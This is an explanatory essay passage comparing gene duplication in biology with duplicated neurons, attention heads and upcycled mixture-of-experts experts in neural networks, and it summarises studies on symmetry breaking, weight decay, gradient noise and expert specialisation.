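In the DDC model, differences between two gene copies arise and spread through the population by chance. In the two-phase model, only the first small difference between two attention heads arises by chance, and the gradient then enlarges it because the network predicts better when the heads separate.

The process is closer to escape from adaptive conflict, since a single head can't favour both a direction and its opposite. But a gene in adaptive conflict already performs both functions before it is duplicated, whereas neither head makes any real use of direction 2 before the two separate. The heads divide a function that the network is only learning as they separate.

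The earliest part of the separation is almost neutral. The change in loss depends on the square of the alignments, so at alignments of 0.01 it is about one ten-thousandth of what the same formula gives at 1. In a small population, drift could easily overwhelm such a slight advantage. Gradient descent can still act on it because each update depends on the slope of the loss, and the differences between heads then compound. Noise from the choice of training sequences can change which direction each head takes, but in the model it doesn't stop them from separating.

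Heads in real networks could still lose functions neutrally, without raising the network's loss. The surplus induction heads are poor candidates, because each one continued to reduce the loss. The first-layer heads that forgot simple multigrams are better candidates, since the second layer had learned some of the same sequences and could have made the forgetting harmless. If heads divided a function neutrally, the loss would stay level while removing each head became more damaging. If the loss instead falls as the heads become individually necessary, as it does in the two-phase model, the division more likely happened because it improved prediction.

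## Copied neurons under gradient descent

Unlike attention heads, duplicate genes begin as identical copies. Their closest counterparts in neural networks are neurons that engineers copy to widen a trained network while preserving what it has learned.

### Copying a neuron without changing the output

*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) introduced a technique for copying neurons, or units, in image classifiers. A unit multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear function, which in a ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with zero. It influences later units through its outgoing weights. To copy a unit, engineers create a second one with the same incoming and outgoing weights, then halve the outgoing weights of both. If the original added 6 to a later sum, each copy adds 3, so the network's output stays the same for every input.

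In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a network widened this way reached the same final accuracy as a wide network that started with random weights, and reached it sooner.

An organism can usually lose either of two fresh gene duplicates, but a network that loses one of two halved copies of a neuron loses half of the original neuron's contribution. The copies are therefore redundant by descent, but neither is a backup for the other. If the original neuron contributed 6, removing either copy takes away 3 and removing both takes away 6, so the interaction is zero. The pair resembles Hahn's example of two genes that each make 50 of the 100 units of enzyme an organism needs.

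### Why equal copies stay equal

Consider two ReLU units that feed a single output:

output = a₁ × max(0, w₁·x) + a₂ × max(0, w₂·x).

Here x is the list of inputs, wᵢ is the list of unit i's incoming weights, and aᵢ is its outgoing weight. The product wᵢ·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Let e be the slope of the loss with respect to the output on one training example. If wᵢ·x is positive, the slopes for the unit's weights are

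slope for aᵢ = e × (wᵢ·x)

slope for wᵢ = e × aᵢ × x.

If wᵢ·x is negative, both slopes are zero. Two units with the same weights therefore have the same slopes.

Suppose both copies have incoming weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of 1, the input is (1, 2), and e is 0.5. Then w·x is 3, the slope for each outgoing weight is 1.5, and the slopes for each copy's incoming weights are 0.5 and 1. After a step of size 0.1, both copies have incoming weights (0.95, 0.9) and an outgoing weight of 0.85. They are still identical, so the next step will also change them by the same amounts.

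The random choice of training examples doesn't separate two copied neurons, because both respond to the same examples. Weight decay shrinks both by the same proportion. The network has more weights than before, but the pair can only do what a single neuron could. A mutation, by contrast, changes only one gene copy.

Something outside this process has to make the copies differ. Dropout can do this by switching off one copy while the other stays on. For training without such randomness, *Net2Net* recommends adding a little noise to the weights of every copy except the first.

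### A line of equivalent splits

The outgoing weights don't have to be equal for the network to work as before. If the two units have the same incoming weights, the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights. Every pair that satisfies

a₁ + a₂ = a

gives the same output as a single unit with outgoing weight a. If a is 2, the split could be 1 + 1, 1.5 + 0.5, 2 + 0 or even 3 − 1. On a graph of a₁ against a₂, these pairs form a straight line along which the loss is perfectly flat.

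Genetic drift acts on gene variants that have no effect, but the randomness in gradient descent affects a weight only through the loss on the sampled examples. Shifting outgoing weight from one copied neuron to the other doesn't change the loss on any of them. The two outgoing weights therefore always receive the same gradient, and random sampling doesn't make the difference between them drift.

An uneven split does affect the incoming weights, because their gradients are proportional to aᵢ. With a split of 1.5 + 0.5, a gradient step moves the first unit's incoming weights three times as far as the second's. The units then stop being copies, and the straight line no longer describes their equivalent settings. Engineers sometimes split the outgoing weights unevenly to make the copies diverge.

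### What weight decay does to a split

Weight decay could in principle favour one unit over two, or an even split over an uneven one. In plain gradient descent, it acts like a cost added to the loss. Leaving out the strength of the decay, a unit's cost is

(‖w‖² + a²) / 2,

where ‖w‖, the norm of the incoming weights, is the square root of the sum of their squares. A unit with an input norm of 2 and an outgoing weight of 2 costs (4 + 4)/2 = 4.

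Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves its output unchanged, but it changes the cost. The same unit with an input norm of 4 and an outgoing weight of 1 costs 8.5. What has to stay fixed is the product of the two numbers, which measures the unit's strength. Since

(‖w‖² + a²)/2 − ‖w‖ × |a| = (‖w‖ − |a|)²/2,

the cost is never less than the strength, and it equals the strength when the input norm and the size of the outgoing weight are equal. Such a unit is balanced.

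The following arrangements all compute the same function. Every unit's incoming weights point in the same direction.

| Arrangement | Unit 1: input norm, outgoing weight | Unit 2: input norm, outgoing weight | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original unit | 2, 2 | none | 4 |
| Fresh copies with halved outputs | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 5 |
| Balanced, 2 + 2 | √2, √2 | √2, √2 | 4 |
| Balanced, 3 + 1 | √3, √3 | 1, 1 | 4 |
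| Balanced, 5 − 1 | √5, √5 | 1, −1 | 6 |

Two fresh copies together have a larger weight-decay penalty than the original unit because each has the full incoming weights but only half the outgoing weight. Weight decay gradually removes this imbalance. After that, one unit of strength 4 has the same penalty as two units whose strengths add up to 4, regardless of how the strength is split.

A spare gene usually decays, but weight decay has no bias against the weaker of two balanced units. In a 3 + 1 split, every weight in the stronger unit is √3 times the corresponding weight in the weaker one. Its gradients and the amounts by which decay shrinks its weights are larger by the same factor, so each step preserves the ratio. The weaker unit therefore neither dies out nor catches up, and the two keep responding to the same inputs, just as equal copies would.

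This neutrality requires outgoing weights of the same sign, since units that partly cancel each other, as in the 5 − 1 case, have a larger total penalty than a single unit. When the units feed many outputs, their lists of outgoing weights must point in the same direction, because otherwise their separate norms add up to more than the norm of the combined list. If decay applies only to the outgoing weights and the incoming weights are equal and fixed, an even split has the smallest penalty (1 for 1 + 1, compared with 2 for 2 + 0). Neutrality also depends on an exact trade between incoming and outgoing weights, which ReLU allows but the smoother functions in many current models don't. The widely used optimizer AdamW rescales the slopes of the loss but not the decay, so its steps don't simply reduce the loss plus this penalty.

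### How noise can pull neurons together

Noise has a stronger effect on units that are almost, but not exactly, alike. *Stochastic Collapse* (Feng Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) studies stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a random batch of examples. In the paper, a set of weight settings is invariant if training that starts inside it can never leave, whatever the batches, batch size or step size. For any two neurons in a layer, the settings that give them identical incoming and outgoing weights form an invariant set. A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 such pairs, each with its own set.

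Let d be a small difference between two neurons. When d = 0, both neurons receive the same update from every batch, so neither the average update nor its random part can change d. When d is close to zero, each part changes d by an amount roughly proportional to d, so each step multiplies d by a random factor.

Random multiplication can shrink a typical difference even while the average difference grows. Suppose each step multiplies the difference d by either 1.6 or 0.5, with equal chances. The average factor is 1.05, so the average of d grows by 5% per step. But one step of each kind multiplies d by 0.8, and ten of each reduce it to about a tenth of its starting value. The average rises only because d becomes very large in a few runs.

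For small steps, the typical growth rate of the difference is

μ − ζ²/2,

where μ is the rate at which the average gradient separates the neurons and ζ is the strength of the noise. If ζ²/2 is larger than μ, neurons that are close enough together tend to merge, even if the network would predict better with them apart. Strong noise of this kind could cancel the exponential growth that separates attention heads in the two-phase model.

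A neuron can also collapse until all its weights are zero. With the usual activation functions, it then receives no gradient and cannot recover, somewhat like a gene that has lost every function. Chen and colleagues derived a condition for a network with one neuron, one input and random errors in its training targets. For an activation function with a slope of 1 at zero, the neuron collapses if it starts close enough to zero and

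ηζ²/2 > |Σxᵢyᵢ| / Σxᵢ²,

where η is the step size, ζ is now the size of the errors, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the inputs and targets. The right-hand side measures how strongly the input predicts the target. Noise therefore removes neurons whose signal is weak, whereas a redundant gene can decay even though its function is vital, as long as the other copy performs it.

In a test for merging in practice, two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, were trained from random starting weights. Many layers ended up with large clusters of neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights were nearly identical. Higher learning rates, meaning larger steps, usually left fewer distinct neurons, as did longer training at a high rate. The longer training also improved accuracy on new images once the rate was lowered.

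These results show that neurons that start out different can become nearly the same. The evidence that noise causes this is less complete. In the theory, the random part of the updates grows with the learning rate divided by the batch size, so reducing the batch size should have a similar effect to raising the learning rate. In the experiments, batch size had complicated effects on the number of distinct neurons. Chen and colleagues also replaced ReLU with a smoother function, since ReLU's extra symmetries may create more invariant sets. The balanced 3 + 1 split is one such set, because its units stay proportional without being identical.

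Noise does not always make units more alike. It can move a network among solutions that have the same average loss but different losses on individual examples. Earlier studies that Chen and colleagues cite proved that random errors in the training targets push networks towards solutions where the loss is less sharply curved. This movement has a direction, unlike the drift of a neutral gene variant, which is equally likely to become more or less common.

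Genetic drift and gradient noise affect copies in nearly opposite ways. Mutations arise separately in each gene copy, and drift can spread them through a population, so the copies diverge over time. In a network, the same random batches update both copies, so exact copies stay identical. If the noise is strong enough, it can also make slightly different copies identical again.

### The symmetry lock in a language model

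If copied neurons stay identical, widening a network adds computation without adding abilities. *SPARKLING* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this state a symmetry lock and tests ways to break it in language models.

Copied neurons can also stay identical under optimizers other than plain gradient descent. AdamW sets each weight's next step using running averages of its recent gradients and their squares. If the copies have identical gradients and identical averages, they take identical steps. Muon, a newer optimizer, adjusts the update to a whole matrix of weights so that its independent directions have similar strength. This adjustment does not separate the copies, because if two halves of the update are identical beforehand, they remain identical afterwards.

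The main experiments used OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.5 billion parameters. Each of its feed-forward layers contains 64 small networks, called experts, and only eight process any one token. The researchers trained the model on 100 billion tokens, doubled the number of neurons in every expert from 512 to 1,024, and then trained the wider model on another 100 billion tokens. Widening each expert is different from copying whole experts, which engineers also do.

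Copying both the incoming and outgoing weights gave the model the smoothest start but the worst final loss. With signal scale matched, the final loss was 2.3276 for full copies, 2.3177 when the new neurons had random incoming weights and copied outgoing weights, and 2.3157 when their incoming weights were zero.

Yu and colleagues broke the symmetry in two ways. They kept AdamW's running averages for the original neurons but reset them to zero for the new ones, so the two groups would take different steps even with the same gradients. Resetting the averages for both groups, or copying them, did not help, because both options treat the two groups alike. They also raised the learning rate of the new neurons by 30% over 250 steps before letting it fall again.

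| Model after 200 billion tokens | Final loss | Average score on 12 benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original width throughout | 2.3673 | 57.26 |
| Widened with plain copies | 2.3276 | 58.96 |
| Copies with small, opposite changes to their weights | 2.3256 | 58.93 |
| Copies with weights split 1:2 | 2.3180 | 59.75 |
| Copies with both of Yu and colleagues' remedies | 2.3153 | 60.30 |
| Full width from the start | 2.3096 | 59.64 |

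Training at full width from the start lowered the loss by 0.0577 compared with the original width. Copying neurons with both remedies achieved 90% of that improvement with 20% less computation.

The success of the 1:2 split is a little surprising, because AdamW divides each gradient by its own recent size, which should remove most of the difference between a large gradient and a small one. Running averages from before the split may have separated the copies during the first few steps, but the experiment does not test this.

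Plain copies achieved 69% of the improvement, so they probably separated to some extent. If they had stayed identical, the wider model could have computed nothing that the narrower one couldn't. It might still have learned at a different speed, since two copies move where one unit moved before, but this seems unlikely to explain so large a gain. The loss alone doesn't show how far the copies separated, and comparing their weights would be a more direct test.

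The size of the problem also varies between models. Yu and colleagues doubled the width of the feed-forward layers in a dense model, which has no separate experts. Their method made almost no difference to the final loss, which was 2.4801, compared with 2.4809 for naive expansion. The average benchmark score was higher with their method, though, at 53.78% against 52.00%.

### Copies that grew apart

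Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Scaling Smart* that copied weights separate without any special treatment. Their method, HyperCloning, doubles the width of a language model's internal vectors and fills the larger weight matrices with scaled copies of the original ones. They used it to enlarge three models, including one from 1 billion to 2.9 billion parameters. The enlarged models reached the final accuracy of models with random starting weights 2.2 to 4 times faster than those models did.

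The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the copied halves of several weight matrices. It started at 1, because the halves were identical, and fell in most of the layers they examined. They also looked at each matrix's singular values, which show how strongly it uses each of its independent directions. Half of these values were zero just after copying, because the copied half added no new directions. After training, the values looked much like those of a model trained from random weights, which indicates that the copies had become substantially different.

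Samragh and colleagues suggest that randomness such as dropout separated the copies, but they don't list dropout among their training settings. Rounding could also have separated them. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and graphics processors don't always use the same order. In *Is Feature Diversity Necessary in Neural Network Initialization?* (2019), Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry found that training suffered when the starting weights had no variety at all, but that even this tiny noise was enough to counteract the harm. In a later version, *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020), they trained a deep image classifier to high accuracy from identical features, with almost all its weights starting at zero.

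A tiny difference is enough to separate two copied neurons if the gradient enlarges it exponentially, as it does with attention heads in the two-phase model. Suppose rounding makes the copies differ by one part in ten million. The difference must grow by a factor of ten million to become substantial, and the time this takes is proportional to the natural logarithm of that factor, which is about 16. For the attention heads, which had a starting alignment of 0.01, the logarithm was 4.6. At the same growth rate, the copied neurons would take about three and a half times as long to separate.

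The symmetry lock therefore holds exactly in the equations but can eventually break on real hardware. This largely reconciles the two studies. Yu and colleagues found that plain copies led to a higher loss than copies they had treated differently, while Samragh and colleagues found that plain copies eventually diverged. Both would be true if the copies separated slowly and the network wasted some of its training in the meantime.

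The copies in HyperCloning may also have had more time. Yu and colleagues' model trained for about 32,000 updates after they widened it. The largest model in Samragh and colleagues' main comparison trained on about 250 billion tokens in much smaller batches, or roughly 190,000 updates or more. But Samragh and colleagues used a lower learning rate, so the number of updates is only a rough guide to how far the weights could move.

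The studies also used different baselines. HyperCloning was compared with random starting weights, and its 2.9-billion-parameter model inherited weights from a smaller model already trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. That head start could outweigh any harm from the lock. The SPARKLING experiments compared several ways of widening the same trained model, so they were better able to reveal the harm.

Adding noise to the starting weights helped little in both studies. In HyperCloning, it brought minimal benefit over plain copies, and in the SPARKLING experiments, small opposite changes to the weights lowered the loss by only 0.002. If rounding already starts to separate the copies, added noise may only make them separate sooner. Treating the two groups of neurons differently for many steps seems to matter more.

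### Starting without exact copies

Engineers can also avoid the lock by not copying neurons. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, tested a method called shrink-zero-perturb. It multiplies the trained weights by 0.4, sets the new weights to zero, and then adds random noise to every weight. The enlarged model performs worse than the small one at first, but it soon recovers.

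In language models of up to 610 million parameters, this method consistently outperformed Net2Net. It also beat HyperCloning in three comparisons with models of up to 287 million parameters. When the researchers enlarged a 77-million-parameter model to 287 million, the loss early in training was 3.14 with shrink-zero-perturb and 4.18 with HyperCloning. By the end, the losses were 1.67 and 1.69. Slow separation of the copies would produce this shrinking gap, but many other early advantages also fade with further training.

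Mallik and colleagues found that weight matrices enlarged with Net2Net effectively used fewer independent directions than those enlarged with shrink-zero-perturb, even though the researchers had added a little noise to the Net2Net copies. Some of the redundancy therefore lasted after the copies had stopped being identical. These language models were trained without weight decay, so decay cannot have kept the copies similar.

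The comparison does not isolate the effect of copying, because shrink-zero-perturb also shrinks the inherited weights and adds more noise. In simpler tests, the choice between copies and zeros to fill the new space made no significant difference by itself. Both versions improved when the researchers added noise, and improved again when they shrank the inherited weights. Yu and colleagues found something similar. With their remedies in place, the final loss was 2.3153 for full copies and 2.3154 for neurons that started with incoming weights of zero.

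New neurons whose weights are all zero can also stay identical. In a network without normalization layers, they receive no gradient, as in the collapsed state that Chen and colleagues describe. Rounding doesn't make them differ, because zero multiplied by any number is exactly zero. Mallik and colleagues enlarged a language model from 32 million to 286 million parameters with different amounts of noise. The final loss was 2.76 without noise, 2.50 with noise of 0.0001, and 2.46 with their standard amount, so very little noise gave most of the improvement. Their model had normalization layers, so the zero-gradient explanation may not apply exactly.

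Inheriting weights also helped less the more the researchers enlarged a model. At a final size of 287 million parameters, Net2Net had lost its advantage over random starting weights by the end of training. Shrink-zero-perturb still had an advantage if the final model was no more than about four times the size of the original, although that limit was highly uncertain.

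## Copied experts in mixture-of-experts models

Engineers also copy whole feed-forward layers to turn an ordinary transformer into a mixture-of-experts model. Like duplicate genes, these copies are redundant because they come from the same original, but they don't all process the same tokens, as copied neurons would.

### Routers and upcycling

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router chooses which of the feed-forward networks, or experts, process each token. The router has a list of weights, rᵢ, for every expert i. For a token with vector x, it computes the scores rᵢ·x, keeps the k experts with the highest scores, and usually converts those scores into routing weights gᵢ that sum to one. The layer's output is

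output = Σ gᵢ × Eᵢ(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and the sum covers only the chosen experts. If k is 2 and the two highest scores are 2 and 1, the routing weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Mixtral 8x7B, a widely studied model from the company Mistral, has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token.

In *Sparse Upcycling*, Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022) introduced a way to build mixture-of-experts models with less compute than training them from scratch. They took a trained dense model and replaced half of its feed-forward layers with mixture-of-experts layers. Each new layer had 32 experts by default, all exact copies of the feed-forward layer it replaced. They kept the rest of the model, gave the router random weights and resumed training.

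Upcycled language models scored 1.5 to 2 points higher on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, than dense models trained further. The upcycled models had received about half as much extra training as the original models' initial training. A mixture-of-experts model that started from random weights needed about 120% of the original model's training computation to catch up with the upcycled one. It improved faster per step, and Komatsuzaki and colleagues think this is partly because its experts could diversify from the start.

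### How routing separates copies

Expert copies can escape the symmetry lock that keeps copied neurons identical because, as Komatsuzaki and colleagues explain, the router sends them different tokens.

Suppose a dense feed-forward layer multiplies its input by a single weight, w. The text contains equal numbers of code and prose tokens, all with an input of 1. The right output is 3 for code and 1 for prose, and the loss is (w − right output)². The layer settles at w = 2, where the slope of the loss is −2 for code and +2 for prose. These slopes cancel, and the loss is 1 on every token.

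Now copy the layer to make two experts, and send each token to one of them. By chance, the random router sends 60% of the code and 40% of the prose to expert 1, and the rest to expert 2. The average slopes are

expert 1: 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 2 = −0.4

expert 2: 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 2 = +0.4.

After one step of size 0.1, the weights are 2.04 and 1.96, so the experts are no longer identical. If the routing never changed, they would settle at 2.2 and 1.8, and the average loss would fall only from 1 to 0.96. The loss can reach zero, with weights of 3 and 1, only if the router learns to send all the code to expert 1 and all the prose to expert 2.

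The router can learn this only after the experts differ. When two experts process a token together, with routing weights g and 1 − g, the slope of the loss with respect to g is

e × [E₁(x) − E₂(x)],

where e is the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output. While the experts are identical, this is zero, so the prediction loss gives the router no reason to prefer either one. The random starting weights have to produce the first difference. After that, a small difference between the experts improves the sorting of tokens, and better sorting increases the difference.

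Experts that receive the same mixture of tokens can also diverge by chance, since each receives different examples. *SpikingBrain* (2025) attributes the gradual divergence of copied experts to random routing and noise in the data.

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Marco-MoE*, are more pessimistic, arguing that identical copies struggle to specialize because their gradients do not differ at the start. The example shows that this claim is too strong for a router with random weights. But their own router starts with weights of zero, which gives every expert the same score on every token. Identical experts would then have no systematic difference in their tokens to learn from.

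Routing can also remove copies from use. An expert that receives no tokens receives no gradient, and if weight decay is used, its weights gradually shrink, much as a spare gene decays. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026), an account of building a model with 460 experts, describes families of cloned experts in which the router sends tokens to one member and starves the others of them. The model then falls back towards 20 useful experts. This is one small group's experience, without a controlled comparison.

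Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025), in *Drop-Upcycling*, observed a similar collapse in a model with eight copied experts per layer. Two experts in each layer processed every token, while most of the others did little or nothing. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to prevent this. One version, which Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Skywork-MoE*, is

Σ (1/n − average routing weight of expert i)²,

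summed over the n experts in a layer. The penalty is zero if every expert receives an equal share of every kind of token, so it can keep copies in use without making them specialize. When Nakamura and colleagues applied their balancing penalty to each layer separately, the model used more of its copies, but neither its training loss nor its performance changed significantly. The additional copies therefore seem to have contributed little that the first two did not.

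### Routing and gene regulation

A router resembles the regulatory elements that switch gene copies on in different tissues, because both determine where a copy works. An expert that handles code and another that handles prose would be like the two zebrafish *engrailed* genes, one active in the fin bud and the other in certain neurons.

Unlike gene copies in the DDC model, which start with the same regulatory elements, upcycled experts start with different router weights, so they process different sets of tokens from the first training step.

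Routing also determines how an expert changes. An expert that processes mostly code receives updates calculated to improve its handling of code, whereas a gene active only in the fin does not receive mutations suited to fins. The expert's updates can in turn change which inputs the router sends to it.

Experts also compete for a fixed number of places. If one expert is missing and the router may choose among the rest, the expert with the next-highest score fills its place and can take over without any change to its own weights. By contrast, a gene that has lost its fin element usually stays off in the fin even if its paralog disappears.

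### How far the copies diverge

In *Router Upcycling*, Ran, Zhao and colleagues (2025) copied each feed-forward layer of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model into eight experts and trained the resulting model on 100 billion tokens. If the router had no preference, each expert would have an average routing weight of 0.125. In the last layer, the averages on computer code ranged from 0.109 to 0.135. The copies therefore specialized only weakly by kind of text, although these averages could hide a finer division, such as one by word or grammatical role.

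The researchers then replaced the router with one built from the model's attention heads, whose weights already distinguish tokens in several ways. On mathematical text, the routing weights now varied much more, from 0.050 to 0.282, and the average benchmark score rose from 43.78 to 45.83. But in the layers for which Ran and colleagues give figures, the experts' outputs were only about 2–4% less similar than with the ordinary router.

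Using 16 experts instead of eight didn't help either. The average score fell from 43.78 to 40.78 with the ordinary router and from 45.83 to 42.45 with the new one. Ran and colleagues suspect that the attention heads were too small to support routing among 16 experts, but this can't explain the fall with the ordinary router. Each expert also received about half as many tokens, so each copy may have had less training.

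Copied experts become less alike with training. Wei and colleagues upcycled a 0.3-billion-parameter model and found that the average similarity between its experts fell steadily, while the similarity between experts trained from random weights stayed at zero. The upcycled model with the most similar experts also had the highest loss, but it had the lowest learning rate, which could have caused both. After 300 billion tokens, the model trained from random weights outperformed all the upcycled ones.

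Mixtral may show how far copied experts diverge in a large released model, though its developers haven't disclosed how they trained it. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (Lo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared the weights of Mixtral's experts with one another and with the feed-forward layers of Mistral 7B, a dense model from the same company. The cosine similarity was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 for pairs of experts, and about 0.6 between an expert and the corresponding Mistral layer. Experts in DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1, which were trained from random weights, had similarities close to zero.

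These figures are roughly what we would expect if the experts had diverged independently from a common ancestor. If each expert has a similarity of 0.6 to the ancestor and their changes are unrelated, the similarity between two experts should be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

The order of the neurons is further evidence of copying. Rearranging the neurons in an expert has no effect on its output, so separately trained experts would not be expected to share an order. Lo and colleagues rearranged one expert's neurons to match another's as closely as possible and measured how well the old order agreed with the new one, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The agreement was 0.75 for Mixtral and about zero for the other two models. Geneticists similarly infer copying from the order of genes on chromosomes, as with the neighbours of the two zebrafish *engrailed* genes. Lo and colleagues conjecture that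 Mixtral's developers upcycled it from Mistral 7B.

However, weights are an imperfect guide to function. Grok-1's experts have almost unrelated weights, but they produced very similar outputs on a short test phrase, which suggests degeneracy.

### Making the copies different

Nakamura and colleagues tried to make the experts differ before training. Their method, Drop-Upcycling, randomly chooses half of the neurons in each copy and replaces their weights with random numbers with the same mean and spread as the originals. Each expert keeps a different half of the original layer. The table gives average scores on 12 Japanese and English benchmarks for models with eight experts per layer, built from dense models of two sizes.

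| Starting point | Built from 152 million parameters | Built from 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model, for comparison | 13.3 | 32.5 |
| Everything random | 16.6 | 34.5 |
| Plain copies | 17.9 | 37.4 |
| Copies first trained on different kinds of text | 18.5 | 38.6 |
| Copies with noise added to half of their weights | 18.6 | 39.1 |
| Copies with half of their neurons replaced | 19.7 | 40.3 |
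| Random experts, other parts copied | 18.9 | 38.9 |

Random experts eventually did better than plain copies at both sizes, so the knowledge in the copied layers helped less than the variety lost by copying. Keeping half of that knowledge worked best. Adding noise also helped more than it had with copied neurons. The noise was large, on the same scale as the dense models' initial random weights.

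Copies that start with different specialities have only a small advantage over identical copies. Wei and colleagues trained separate versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on Chinese, English and code, updating only the feed-forward layers. They then built eight experts from three Chinese copies, three English copies, one code copy and one copy of the original. After 90 billion tokens of joint training, the loss was less than 0.01 lower than with eight copies of the original. Preparing the specialists took as much computing time as training the combined model on about 150 billion tokens.

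The experts started out less varied than this suggests, because each of two groups still contained three identical experts. Dividing the work by language and subject may also be a poor choice. The similar method in Nakamura and colleagues' table, which prepared specialists in Japanese, English and code, beat plain copying by 0.6 and 1.2 points but needed 300 billion extra tokens of training.

*SPRI* (Shan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested upcycling with much less data, about 6,900 hours of speech for translation from English into 15 languages. They measured translation quality with BLEU, and diversity as one minus the average cosine similarity between the experts' output matrices. Their own method splits the original output matrix into independent parts and gives scaled-down versions of different parts to different groups of experts.

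| Method | Diversity before training | BLEU after training |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model, no experts | – | 19.66 |
| Plain copies | 0.01% | 17.19 |
| Copies with noise | 2% | 18.36 |
| Drop-Upcycling | 99.99% | 18.85 |
| SPRI | 88.02% | 22.24 |

The diversity figures describe the starting weights, so they don't show how far plain copies diverged during training. The figure for Drop-Upcycling is also surprisingly high. If each expert kept a random half of its neurons, any two would share about a quarter, and diversity should be about 75%. Shan and colleagues may have replaced more of each expert than Nakamura and colleagues did.

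Even so, diversity alone doesn't determine performance. Drop-Upcycling produced the most varied experts but did worse than the dense model, probably because there was too little data to restore the knowledge it had erased. Jiang and colleagues, who trained on 5 trillion tokens, chose Drop-Upcycling and also cut each original layer into slices before copying. In the larger of their two models, each layer has 256 experts, 64 from each of four slices.

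### What the copies come to do

Plain copies seem to remain largely redundant. The router's choice among them depends only weakly on the kind of text, and using more copies made little difference in Nakamura and colleagues' experiment. With Drop-Upcycling, however, certain experts processed mainly Japanese, English or code.

The dense model already handled all three, so the experts seem to have divided an old function. This resembles escape from adaptive conflict more than neutral loss, because an expert that rarely processes Japanese can improve on code without making Japanese worse. But half of each expert's neurons were new, and a preference for code doesn't show whether the expert does something the original layer couldn't.

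Removing experts one at a time could show whether each copy has become necessary. No one seems to have published such a test on a model known to have been upcycled. The closest evidence comes from Mixtral, which may or may not have been upcycled.

In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) deleted one of Mixtral's 256 experts, from an early layer, and the model's average score on nine benchmarks fell from 67.84 to 49.38. Random deletions left the average at 67.82. The critical expert produces extremely large values that cause later attention heads to direct attention to a default position. If Mixtral is upcycled, at least one copied expert has become indispensable while the other copies of the same original have not.

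That wouldn't establish subfunctionalization, which requires the other copies to have kept something that this copy lost. The original layer may have produced the same large values, in which case this copy kept an old function and the others lost it. Su and colleagues also found a few such experts in every other mixture-of-experts model they examined, so their importance may be unrelated to copying.

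Removing experts in groups shows how much overlap remains. *Efficient Expert Pruning for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2024) reports that Mixtral 8x7B performed better on most datasets when it kept only four experts per layer, chosen by a search. Each dataset covers a narrow task, so the removed experts might still matter for other tasks. *Diversifying the Expert Knowledge for Task-Agnostic Pruning in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) instead selected experts by the similarity of their weights. Pruning the larger Mixtral 8x22B this way, and merging some of its experts, lowered its average performance by only 2.8%.

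Upcycling would allow a more decisive version of the yeast rescue tests, because engineers can keep the ancestor, the original feed-forward layer. They could remove each expert from an upcycled model, alone and in pairs, and put the original layer in its place. If this restored performance in every case, the experts would have divided that layer's functions among themselves. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the rest of the network has also changed during training and the original layer might no longer work with it.
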